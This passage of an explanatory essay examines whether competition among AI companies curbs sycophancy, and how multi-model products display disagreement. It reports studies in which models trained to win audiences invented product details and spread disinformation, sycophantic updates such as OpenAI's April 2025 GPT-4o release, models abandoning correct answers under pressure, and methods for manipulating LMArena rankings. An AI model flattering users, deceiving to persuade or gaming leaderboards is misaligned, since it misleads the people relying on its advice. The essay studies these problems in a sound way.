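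A bank could run that test on old loan files. Collina and colleagues have a similar buyer in mind, such as an employer that signs a contract with one AI company after a trial period. But the restaurant owner has opened only one restaurant, so she has almost no cases to test with.

The third result also requires the user to choose an adviser rather than an answer. The restaurant owner chose an answer, and a company can win over users who choose that way by offering a model that approves everything. The first result allows the user to read every answer, but requires her to weigh them all correctly, including the refusals.

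Collina and colleagues call their analysis highly stylised. They acknowledge that equilibria are hard to compute even in simpler games, and that real users may not draw the right conclusions from a model's answers. They also assume that companies commit to a fixed model, which may become less realistic as AI systems remember and adapt more.

### Biases that every company shares

The companies' biases must also offset one another. Suppose 60% of plans like the restaurant owner's are good, and every AI company earns the same commission on every loan, whichever model the borrower consulted. Each company gets 1 point when the user makes the right decision and another 1.5 points when she borrows.

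If every model recommends every loan, she learns nothing from the recommendations. She borrows each time because a plan is more likely to be good than bad, and each company scores 0.6 + 1.5 = 2.1. If one company offered a model that could tell good plans from bad and reported honestly, she would switch to it and borrow only for the good ones, and that company would score 1 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 1.9. No company gains by offering an honest model, so she keeps making the right decision 60% of the time, compared with 100% if she had an aligned model.

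Competition fails here because every weighted average of the companies' scores includes the same 1.5 for borrowing. The smallest possible ε is 0.75, so the theorem allows a loss of up to 1.5, which is more than the user can lose. Competition would also fail if every company scored 1.5 whenever she did what she had hoped to do, and adding more such companies would not help.

The theory also assumes that AI companies care only about what the user does and gain nothing from being chosen. Real ones earn money from subscriptions and advertising, so their most obvious motive is to attract users. That motive would help a user who chooses by results, because companies would win her by giving good advice. But if she chooses by how the conversation feels, every company has the same reason to flatter her.

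### Testing the theory with language models

Collina and colleagues tested whether a mixture of imperfect advisers can match a user's values better than any single one. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini score 1,000 moral scenarios as an ordinary person would, and treated those scores as the user's. They created 100 imperfect advisers by rewording the instruction. The best weighted average of the advisers had a mean squared error 52% lower than the best single adviser's. On film ratings, where real people's average ratings represented the user, the reduction was 71%.

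A simple average did much worse, and on films it did worse than the best single adviser. This is consistent with the theory, which requires only that suitable weights exist, not that the user knows them. But it does mean that giving each chatbot equal weight may not cancel out their biases.

In a third test, the researchers compared individual Americans' answers to opinion polls with those of nine language models. Again, the best mixture of models came closer to a person's answers than the best single model did.

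These tests show that the condition can be approximately true, but they are not strict. In the moral scenarios, the same model represented both the user and all her advisers, so a fault built into that model would not have counted as an error. The tests also measured average error, while the theorems require the error to be small for every action and every set of facts. None of the tests measured how far the models share a tendency to please the user.

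The researchers also simulated small markets with up to six companies, each represented by a table of scores. They programmed the simulated user to choose the company with the best expected outcome. She never did worse than the theory predicted and often did better. In most cases, adding a second company improved her results significantly.

### When companies can tailor models to each user

The first theory covers a single user, or many users who want the same thing. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends it to users with different aims. If companies can offer each user a different model, and their biases offset one another for each user separately, every user does nearly as well as with an aligned model that has the information all the companies share.

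If each company must offer everyone the same model, competition can fail completely. In one example, two companies know a fact that two users need. The first company wants to tell user 1 but cares more about keeping the fact from user 2, and the second company has the same preferences with the users swapped. A model open to everyone informs both users or neither, so both companies withhold the fact. If the companies can offer each user a different model, the first informs user 1 and the second informs user 2.

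A stricter condition can restore the guarantee for a common model. What a company wants must be roughly a mixture of what its users want. The researchers tested both conditions on survey data, treating political, religious and other groups as the users. Mixtures of models matched the groups' opinions better as the number of models grew, but the fit was uneven. Among political groups, very conservative respondents were the hardest to match.

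In this theory, personalisation only gives a company more ways to win over a user who still judges it by results. Real personalisation also gives the model information about what the user wants to hear, and in tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, user profiles made models more sycophantic. A chatbot's memory could therefore improve advice for users who check outcomes but worsen it for those who don't.

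### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when the audience judges only the message. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. A model wrote two versions for each subject, and twenty simulated people read both and chose one. GPT-4o-mini played all twenty, using different life stories.

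The researchers then trained each model on the versions that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, they also trained the models to predict the reasons the audience gave. They compared the trained models with the originals on 1,024 new subjects per task and used GPT-4o to check the messages for false or harmful content. The table gives the results for the second method, which on average won over more of the audience than the first.

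| Task | Model | Share of contests won against the original | Problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresenting the product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
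| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

One trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The models did this despite instructions to stay truthful. Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements also became more common, as did social media posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour.

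El and Zou call this pattern "Moloch's Bargain", meaning competitive success at the expense of alignment. Their headline figures make the effect look more dramatic than the table does, partly because they give relative increases. The 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media was from about 17 posts to 49 out of 1,024. For sales, the rise was only about four pitches for each model. The headline figures for sales and elections also pair the gain from one training run with the harm from another.

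The results also depended on the audience. When the researchers replaced the life stories with demographic details such as age and income, the trained models again won more contests. Misrepresentation and populism rose on average, but disinformation in the campaign statements did not, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

Because the audiences were simulated, El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. This confirms that the training made the pitches more persuasive, but not that real customers would keep rewarding false claims, because nobody in the experiment received the product. El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish made-up claims, which might reduce the problem.

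El and Zou's experiment removes the assumption the optimistic theory depends on most, that the user can see how advice turns out. The doctor in that theory sees which patients recover, but the experiment's audiences could reward only what sounded best. Choosing messages by how they sounded seems to have increased dishonesty, though most of the winning messages were not deceptive.

### How votes become a ranking

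Public leaderboards might supply the track record that a single user lacks. LMArena, the site that began as Chatbot Arena, keeps the two models unnamed while visitors compare their answers. The site combines the votes using the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a score ξ and assumes that model A beats model B with probability:

P(A beats B) = e^(ξ_A) / (e^(ξ_A) + e^(ξ_B))

Equal scores mean an even chance of winning, and if A leads by 0.4, it wins about 60% of the time. The site finds the scores that best fit all the votes, then ranks the models by score.

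Such a ranking lets people choose an adviser before they see its answer to their own question. But the voters chose between answers they had just read, usually without learning how the advice turned out. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that these voters preferred the more agreeable answer 59% of the time. If agreeableness alone explained that preference, a model that was always more agreeable than an otherwise equal rival would lead it by about 0.36 in log-odds, or roughly 63 points on the scale that LMArena publishes. The true effect is probably smaller, since the more agreeable answer was often the better one too.

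Companies could also manipulate the rankings directly. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of doing so in *Leaderboard Hacking*, using a public set of about 100,000 LMArena votes covering 55 models. The methods exploit a weakness in the scoring system, which lets votes comparing other models affect a model's rank.

If a company wants its model A to overtake model B, its supporters can vote for a weaker model C whenever C is compared with B. This lowers B's score even though A isn't in the comparison. Fleisig and colleagues could raise a model by as many as 20 places by adding up to 10,000 strategic votes. Voters would need to recognise the models without seeing their names, but this proved feasible, especially for models that anyone can download.

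A company can get a similar result by entering extra models. If model A usually beats model C, and C usually beats model B, adding copies of C gives A more wins and B more losses. Adding ten copies of a well-chosen model raised another model from 19th place to 4th.

The method that is hardest to detect uses only honest votes. Supporters ask the kinds of questions their model is especially good at answering and vote for the answer they prefer. One model rose from 33rd to 18th place when the researchers added votes on prompts in Hungarian. Combining this method with extra models raised one model by 45 places.

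Fleisig and colleagues did not try any of this on the live site, so the experiment shows that it is possible but not that companies have done it. The number of votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard. LMArena's main text ranking has more than 5 million votes, so adding the same proportion would take about 500,000. Specialised rankings, such as the one for code, are closer in size to the one in the experiment.

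One defence, giving more weight to wins by strong models, reduced the largest rise gained through extra entries from 15 places to 8, but slightly increased the average rise. Another, giving each type of prompt equal weight, would make it harder to flood the site with favourable questions. Neither would stop honest voters from preferring answers that agree with them.

The leaderboard's procedures have also caused controversy. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an earlier study that Fleisig and colleagues cite, argued that testing models before release gave some companies more data than others. How far this distorted the rankings is still disputed.

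### The update that OpenAI withdrew

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows how users' approval can influence a model. OpenAI's fullest account of the update, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that the company scores a model's answers in training with a mixture of reward signals, and that for this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

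OpenAI believes this change and others together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company called this an early assessment and gave no figures for how much the ratings contributed, so the episode doesn't prove that they were the main cause.

The checks before release failed for a similar reason. OpenAI gave the new model to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. The company's standard tests of behaviour also looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users liked it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

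The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. Flattery that had appealed to people in a short trial became a public embarrassment within days. Users can evidently punish obvious sycophancy, but they are less likely to notice a model that flatters a little less, or one that simply approves a loan.

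OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block its release even when users like the model. In a shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when users come to regret bad advice, but someone who never discovers that the advice was wrong may remain satisfied for years.

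### Whether companies now train against sycophancy

At least one company says it has since done so. In 2026, Anthropic added new training data on personal guidance for Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. In conversations about relationships, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6, and the improvement extended to other subjects.

Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures on sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier judged whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, subjects on which a user can rarely show that the advice was wrong.

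The figures come from the company that sells the model, and its classifier may share the model's blind spots. Still, they show that a company can reduce sycophancy by training against it before users demand it. They don't show an industry-wide decline, and Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear trend in sycophancy since 2024 when they compared 54 models.

A company that wants to reduce sycophancy may also be hindered by its own training tools. The Decoder describes an Anthropic study of the scoring models that guide training. Even a model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes gave a higher score to an answer that could weaken the user's autonomy than to an available one that would not. The researchers warned that standard training may not solve the problem if the ratings used to build such a model mainly reflect short-term satisfaction.

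### When users' choices reward accuracy

The optimistic theory and the discouraging evidence are compatible because the users in them reward different things. The timing of a rating alone can reverse which model wins. Suppose that half of all plans are good, and every user hopes for approval and rates the model as soon as it answers. The model that is right 80% of the time approves 50% of plans and gets a thumbs-up for each of those. The lenient model approves 77.5%, so it gets many more thumbs-ups.

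If users instead rated the advice only after learning whether it was right, the more accurate model would win by 80% to 67.5%. If some ratings were early and others late, it would win only if more than about 69% were late. In practice, some late ratings would also be missing, because a user who drops a plan seldom learns whether it would have worked.

Which model a company prefers also depends on which outcomes it counts. Out of 100 plans, users of the more accurate model would carry out 50, of which 40 would succeed and 10 would fail. Users of the lenient model would carry out about 78, of which roughly 48 would succeed and 30 would fail. A company that counted only satisfied customers would prefer the lenient model even after every outcome was known, and would have to count failures too before it preferred the more accurate one.

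Users' choices are therefore most likely to reward accuracy when mistakes show up quickly and harm the person who chose the adviser. A programmer soon finds out whether a model's code runs. A firm that tests several models on old cases can choose between them before it faces a new case where it hopes for a particular answer. Competition for such customers should improve advice even if every company is biased, as long as their biases differ.

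Users tend to choose advisers that agree with them when the outcome comes late or never, or when they read the answers before choosing. Personal advice and large one-time decisions often meet both conditions. Even then, users may not prefer agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants slightly preferred less sycophancy, but that preference is too weak for a company to rely on.

Answer-shopping gives the companies especially misleading feedback. The restaurant owner spent more time with the third model, and perhaps gave it a thumbs-up, but stopped using the two models that warned her. If she defaults on the loan two years later, the company may have replaced the third model by then, and her approval may have helped train its successor.

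## How to show users that models disagree

The restaurant owner read her three answers in separate windows, so she could no longer see the two refusals when the third model offered to draft the loan application. Several companies now sell products that send one question to multiple models and show the answers together. The designers of these products decide how much of a disagreement the user sees and whether another model tries to settle it first.

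### Answers side by side

Researcher, the research tool in Microsoft's Copilot, has a mode called Model Council that sends a question to an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model at the same time, and each writes a complete report. According to Microsoft's *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a judge model then compares the reports and summarises where they agree, where they differ and what only one of them contains. Microsoft says both reports stay available in full.

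Keeping the full reports protects the user against a bad summary, because she can look up what the judge model left out. With two models there is no majority to follow, so if they conflict, she has to find some other reason to prefer one.

That reason may simply be that she likes one report better. Microsoft tells users that they can compare the two perspectives and "choose the output (or combine insights) with higher confidence". A user who does this is choosing an answer, and her extra confidence is justified only if she has better grounds than preference. OneAnswerAI, a small mobile app that consults models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, makes the choice even easier. In *OneAnswerAI compares AI models for answers*, Foroudian describes a "Picking Mode" for people who prefer one model's output. Someone who knows which model handles tax questions best can use this mode to choose an adviser,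 but it is just as convenient for shopping for a preferred answer.

*The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025) tested how people respond to several answers on one screen. All the answers came from GPT-4, an old OpenAI model, so the experiment tested the display rather than a panel of different advisers. Nineteen people, nearly all graduate students, each considered one question with a single answer, with ten answers, and with ten answers in which matching colours marked similar sentences. The number of answers had no significant effect on how much they trusted the system or how hard they found the task, though a study this small could easily miss a moderate effect.

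In the interviews, one participant who saw the model contradict itself on a logic puzzle concluded that it had "no idea what it's talking about". Another asked whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn, got the same basic answer every time, and said the answers were so consistent that there would be no need even to check Google. That is too much trust to place in one model's agreement with itself. A third participant thought the varied answers showed that the system was knowledgeable.

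A participant who had asked for advice on work and life trusted the ten answers more than one because "I can always find some information that I really approve of". The display was meant to expose uncertainty, but it made it possible to shop for a welcome answer without consulting a second chatbot.

Users may also be drawn to whichever answer contains something new. In *LLMartini* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 19 people spent a week using a website that displayed answers from up to four models as cards in a row. On average, participants looked at answers from 3.26 models per question. In interviews, they said they valued "surprise", meaning a useful point they had not expected, and that it made an answer seem more reliable. The surprising point could be a warning that the other models missed, or it could be made up. Users can't tell which from a side-by-side display unless it also includes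 a way to check the point.

### One merged answer

Reading several reports takes time, so other products have a model combine them. Perplexity, an AI search company, also calls its version Model Council. CIOL, a technology news site, reports that three models answer the question and a separate model reviews their answers, resolves conflicts where it can and writes a single response. The response still marks where the models agreed and diverged, but the merging model has some freedom to decide which conflicts count as resolved.

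OpenRouter gives software developers access to many companies' models through one service. In its *Fusion*, released in June 2026, a panel of models answers the question and a judge model lists the points of consensus, the contradictions, the points that only some models covered and those that none did. OpenRouter says the list goes to the model that writes the final answer, so the user may not see it. That model could report a contradiction or take one side without mentioning the disagreement.

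Customers can replace both the panel and the judge. The default judge is the latest version of Anthropic's Claude Opus, which is also one of the three models on the standard high-quality panel, so it compares its own answer with the other two. According to OpenRouter, it also writes the final answer when a customer uses Fusion directly. This arrangement doesn't show that the model favours its own answers, but a customer who wants a judge from outside the panel has to select one.

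vLLM's *Beyond One Model* (2026) objects that a hosted service of this kind hides most of the process. vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, offers a competing version that returns one answer with a record of which models took part and what happened. vLLM has its own product to promote, and OpenRouter's customers can also look up which models ran. In both cases, the record helps the developer who builds an application more than the person who reads its answers, unless the developer passes it on.

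| Product | What the user receives | Where disagreement appears | Who chooses the judge or merging model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Model Council | Two full reports and a summary | In the summary and the reports | Microsoft |
| Perplexity's Model Council | One merged answer | Marked in the answer | Perplexity |
| OpenRouter's Fusion | One merged answer | In an analysis for the model that writes the answer | The customer, or OpenRouter by default |
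| vLLM's version | One merged answer | In the judge's analysis, with a record for the operator | The operator |

The earlier example, with three independent models and even starting odds, shows what a user loses if the merged answer hides a disagreement. If all three models approve, the plan has a 98% chance of being good. If two approve and one refuses, the chance is 80%. If the merging model follows the majority and the user learns only that the merged answer is favourable, she can't tell these two cases apart and should put the chance at 90%.

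For a small purchase, she would go ahead whether the models all approved or split. But if going ahead with a bad plan does six times as much harm as missing a good one, she should want at least an 86% chance (six in seven) that the plan is good. Only unanimous approval meets that threshold. If she saw only the merged answer, she would borrow even when the models split.

LLMartini, the system that Shi and colleagues built after their week-long trial, is designed to combine the answers without hiding their differences. It cuts each answer into short units of meaning and compares them. When several models make the same point, it merges their versions into unmarked text. A point from only one model appears in that model's colour, and when models address the same matter differently, the user can switch between their versions. If the answers differ too much to merge, the system recommends showing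 them side by side.

Eighteen people completed 12 tasks with LLMartini and 12 by switching between chatbots and combining the answers themselves. LLMartini cut the average time from 3.4 to 2.6 minutes. On 100-point scales, it scored 76 for ease of use, compared with 50 for switching, and 41 for effort required, compared with 60. But a task counted as finished when the user found the result acceptable, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the merged answers were more accurate.

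The unmarked text is the riskiest part of the display because a mistake that all the models share would appear there. Shi and colleagues left this text plain partly to indicate consensus and reliability, and some participants did use the merged passages to judge which information was reliable. Some participants also noticed that merging long answers could drop details, so they went back to the originals.

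LLMartini also lets users hide any passage. A placeholder marks the gap on the screen, but the copy button copies only the visible passages. The restaurant owner could hide both refusals and send her business partner a document that seemed to come from three models. A safer copy function would add a line stating how many models objected and to what.

### Vote counts

A vote count replaces the models' answers with a number, such as "two of three models advise waiting". It protects the user from one model's random mistake. *The Star Chamber*, a tool from Mozilla.ai, applies this idea to code. It has several companies' models review the same code and groups their comments by how many models agree, but still shows disagreements and points that only one model raised. A programmer can start with the faults that most models found and then look at the rest. This design suits code because the programmer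 can test a single model's objection by running the program.

The count misleads users when the majority makes the same mistake. In a logic puzzle from Swoopes and colleagues' experiment, Keira and Clarissa have brothers, and Olive has a sister. Keira is the oldest child in her family, while Clarissa and Olive are the youngest in theirs. The question is who has an elder brother. Of the ten answers that Swoopes and colleagues print, eight open by naming Keira, who can't have an elder brother because she is the oldest, and two open with Clarissa, the right answer.

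A display that reported "8 of 10: Keira" would have made the answer look well supported and hidden the model's confusion. Several of the eight answers contradict themselves, and one ends by concluding that the answer is Clarissa. A user who read the reasoning could have found the mistake. GPT-4 is old and current models should solve this puzzle easily, but a majority of answers can be wrong in the same way on harder questions.

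Some products also discard information that only a minority of models give. Foroudian reports that OneAnswerAI flags disagreements but accepts only information supported by a consensus. This should remove many invented facts, since two models seldom invent the same one. It could also remove a true fact that only one model noticed. If two models consider the new branch's prospects and only the third works out that the repayments exceed the owner's income, a strict consensus rule would delete the most important calculation.

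A count also makes the models look more independent than they are. When Kohli's nine models all agreed, a count would have shown "9 of 9", although the nine provided only about as much information as two independent judges. A better display would state how often the panel's unanimous answers to similar questions had been right. The company would need past questions with known answers to calculate this figure, and should leave it out where it has no such questions.

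### An exchange of arguments

A product can have the models criticise one another instead of reporting their verdicts separately. Brooks did this by hand when he passed replies between ChatGPT and Gemini. The criticism can bring out a reason that was missing from the first adviser's answer, which a count of verdicts would not show.

Microsoft's closest equivalent is Critique, another mode in Researcher. According to Microsoft, a GPT model writes a report and Claude revises it before the user receives it. The reviewing model checks whether the sources are reputable, whether the report covers the whole question and whether each important claim has a citation. gauravanand describes Critique as the default, whereas users have to select Model Council. A user who leaves the settings alone will therefore get one revised report instead of two that may conflict.

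Microsoft tested Critique on DRACO, a set of 100 difficult research tasks, and another model, GPT-5.2, graded the reports against detailed criteria. Critique scored 3.3 points higher than a single model in Researcher for breadth and depth of analysis, 3.0 higher for presentation and 2.6 higher for factual accuracy. The improvement was statistically significant in eight of ten subject areas. This is good evidence that a second model can improve a report. But the grades measured the finished report, not the reader's decision. A reader who receives only that report can't reconsider an objection that the second model has already settled.

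To settle the argument herself, the user has to recognise which side is right, and research on explained advice gives some reason to doubt that she can. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 16 experimental conditions in which an AI system gave reasons or other supporting information, and found no clear pattern of people becoming better at telling right advice from wrong. Dermatologists who saw explanations with an AI's skin cancer diagnoses were no more accurate than those who saw only the diagnoses.

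Many of those explanations were simple, such as highlighted words or similar examples, and no second adviser challenged them. A rebuttal may help more if it points to a false step that the user can check. For example, the user can easily verify "Your loan calculation leaves out the interest" with a calculator. When a claim is harder to verify, such as "Customers in that area are loyal", the user may just follow whichever model writes more persuasively.

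An exchange can also end in agreement for bad reasons. In UNESCO's test, some models abandoned correct answers after an objection that gave no reasons, so a model that was right could give way to one that was wrong. The models may also share a mistake, in which case neither will point it out. The display should therefore record each model's answer before the exchange begins, show who changed position, and quote the evidence that prompted the change. These precautions are inferred from how models behave under pressure and have not been tested as a design.

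Another approach is to show which evidence supports each part of an answer. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that breaks an AI answer and its source papers into separate claims. It marks claims in the answer that the papers don't support, and claims in the papers that the answer left out. A single model, Google's Gemini, writes the answers, but the same method could break down a panel's answers.

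In the experiment, 26 scientists and engineers at NASA edited two AI-written texts of about 300 words on the exploration of Mars, one with PaperTrail and the other with an ordinary display that linked to source passages. They trusted the AI less with PaperTrail (3.68 against 4.22 on a seven-point scale), but they kept about as much of its text. On a scale where 1 means no changes, their reliance was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it.

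Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning a new interface in limited time left participants with little energy for editing. Participants also rated PaperTrail as less usable (4.48 against 5.05 out of 7). But the measure of reliance counts how many words changed, not which ones, so someone who corrected a single disastrous figure would score almost the same as someone who corrected nothing. The experiment therefore shows that greater distrust did not lead to more rewriting, but not whether participants caught the serious errors.

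### Sending disagreements to a further check

PaperTrail's users became more suspicious but still had to decide for themselves what to do about it. A product can instead have a fixed rule that sends every disagreement to somebody else. Berger and colleagues tested such a rule, which they call a hybrid confirmation tree and which is a form of independent aggregation:

1. A person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer.
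2. An AI system judges the same case separately.
3. If the two answers match, that answer stands.
4. If they differ, a second person judges the case, also without AI advice, and that judgement decides it.

The procedure keeps people from deferring to the AI, because they answer without seeing its advice. It also keeps the first person from stubbornly rejecting good advice, because the second person decides.

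Berger and colleagues compared this procedure with ordinary AI advice, where one person sees the AI's answer and makes the final decision. They used ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether an offender would be arrested again. Independent aggregation was more accurate on all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall.

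The advantage came from how the two methods handle disagreement between the person and the AI. When the AI disagreed and was right, people who received its advice adopted its answer in only 34% of cases, while a second person who judged the case independently sided with the AI in 71%. When the AI disagreed and was wrong, people who received its advice kept their own correct answer in 80% of cases, while the second person rejected the AI's answer in only 47%.

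The averages across the datasets roughly show what happens in 100 cases, assuming people keep their answer when the AI agrees with it.

| First person and AI | Cases | Right after ordinary advice | Right after independent aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree and are right | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Agree and are wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Disagree, AI is right | 21 | 7 | 15 |
| Disagree, AI is wrong | 13 | 10 | 6 |
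| All cases | 100 | 73 | 77 |

Independent aggregation gains eight cases where the AI is right and loses four where it is wrong, so its benefit depends on the AI being right more often than not. Berger and colleagues found that it beat ordinary advice by 10.4 points when the AI was right and trailed it by 11.9 points when the AI was wrong. At those rates, it would do worse than ordinary advice if the AI were right in fewer than about 53% of cases, but the AI was right in 77% of cases in these datasets.

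Someone who followed the AI every time would have matched that last figure, being right in about 77 cases out of 100. In some datasets, people did add accuracy that the AI lacked, but Berger and colleagues' main reason for keeping people involved is that a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can be legally and ethically accountable for a decision.

The procedure also has one advantage in this comparison, since it brings in a second person for disputed cases (20–49% of cases, depending on the task) and ordinary advice does not. When the second person came from the most accurate third of participants, accuracy was about 6 to 17 points higher than with ordinary advice, depending on the first person's skill, but it was about 1 to 3 points lower when the second person came from the least accurate third.

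The researchers simulated the procedure by pairing answers that people had already given, rather than running it live, so the second person never knew there was a disagreement to settle. Someone who did know might take more care, or might try to guess which answer came from the AI. A live version could also avoid both effects by presenting the disputed case as an ordinary one.

The study involved one AI system and two people, whereas the user of a panel might prefer a second AI model as the tiebreaker because it is cheaper. Berger and colleagues' formula shows what this would change. Let p be the accuracy of each person and q the accuracy of the AI, and assume that their errors are independent. The final answer is then right with probability:

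pq + p²(1 − q) + (1 − p)qp

The three terms are the probabilities that the first person and the AI are both right, that only the first person is right and the second person agrees with the first, and that only the AI is right and the second person agrees with it. If p is 0.7 and q is 0.8, the result is 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168 = 0.826, or 82.6%.

A second AI model that is also right 80% of the time would raise this to 86.4% if its errors were independent of the first model's. But if the errors had a correlation of 0.78, the level Spiro found in forecasting, the figure would be only 81.4%. A person less accurate than either model would then be the better tiebreaker, because that person makes different mistakes. This advantage shrinks if people and AI tend to fail on the same cases, and the 47% in Berger and colleagues' data suggests they often do.

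The procedure never checks the ten cases in a hundred where the first person and the AI agree on a wrong answer. Sycophancy would make such cases more common. If the restaurant owner is the first person and the model picks up on the answer she wants, the two will agree about the loan and the question will never go to an accountant. The first judgement should come from someone with no stake in the answer, or the model should at least be asked before it can learn the owner's view.

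### A display for a split on urgent care

Suppose a man has had a sore, slightly swollen calf since a long flight two days ago. He asks three models whether he needs to see a doctor today. Two of the answers are that he has probably strained a muscle and should rest it for a week. The third is that he could have a blood clot and should get the calf examined today.

A vote count would show that two of three models classified the problem as not urgent. A merged answer might read "probably a strain, though you may wish to consult a doctor". Both summaries would be accurate, but the user could still stay at home with a clot after reading either one. The display below starts with the disagreement and includes what he should do about it.

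| Part of the display | What the user reads | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | The models disagree about whether you should be examined today. | Evidence: Lu and colleagues found that people relied less on an AI when a second opinion contradicted it, whether the AI was right or wrong |
| Disputed fact | Does the swelling come from a strained muscle or a blood clot? Your description can't settle this. | Inference: the user needs to know what a check has to establish |
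| Cost of each error | If you wait and it is a clot, it could travel to your lungs and kill you. If you go and it is a strain, you lose a few hours. | Inference from the arithmetic of unequal costs |
| Next check | Phone a doctor or nurse advice line today and ask whether you need a scan. If you have chest pain or trouble breathing, call an ambulance now. | Partly evidence: Berger and colleagues' second judge improved accuracy, but they did not test a panel of chatbots or a nurse |
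| Original answers | Read all three answers in full. | Partly evidence: some LLMartini users needed the originals when merging dropped details |

The screen should show how much harm each error would do, because that can justify going against the majority. Suppose that before asking, the man has a 10% chance of having a clot, and that each model independently recommends urgent care for 80% of people with a clot and 20% of people with a strain. If one model warns him and two reassure him, the warning and one reassurance cancel out, and the other reassurance lowers his chance of a clot to 2.7%. If missing a clot does 50 times as much harm as an unnecessary visit, he should be examined whenever the chance is above 2%, so he should still go even though most of the models reassured him.

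If one of the two reassuring models repeats the other's mistake, they count as a single reassurance. That cancels the warning, and the chance of a clot is still 10%. The display therefore leaves the tally out of the heading, although the user can still count the answers. People may decide better without a tally, but an experiment would have to test that.

The display is short because PaperTrail's more detailed display was harder to use and did not make people edit more. It also names only one next step, because a user who gets a list of checks can choose the most comforting one, such as asking a fourth chatbot.

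At the error rates above, about half of the people with a strain would get at least one warning from three independent models, so sending every warning to a nurse would produce many unnecessary calls. A telephone service can cope with these more easily than an emergency department can cope with unnecessary visits, so the first check should use the fewest resources needed to decide whether a more intensive check is necessary.

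A few people with a clot would still get three reassuring answers, and more would if the models tended to make the same mistakes. The advice to call an ambulance for chest pain or trouble breathing should therefore stay on the screen even when all three models agree that nothing is wrong.
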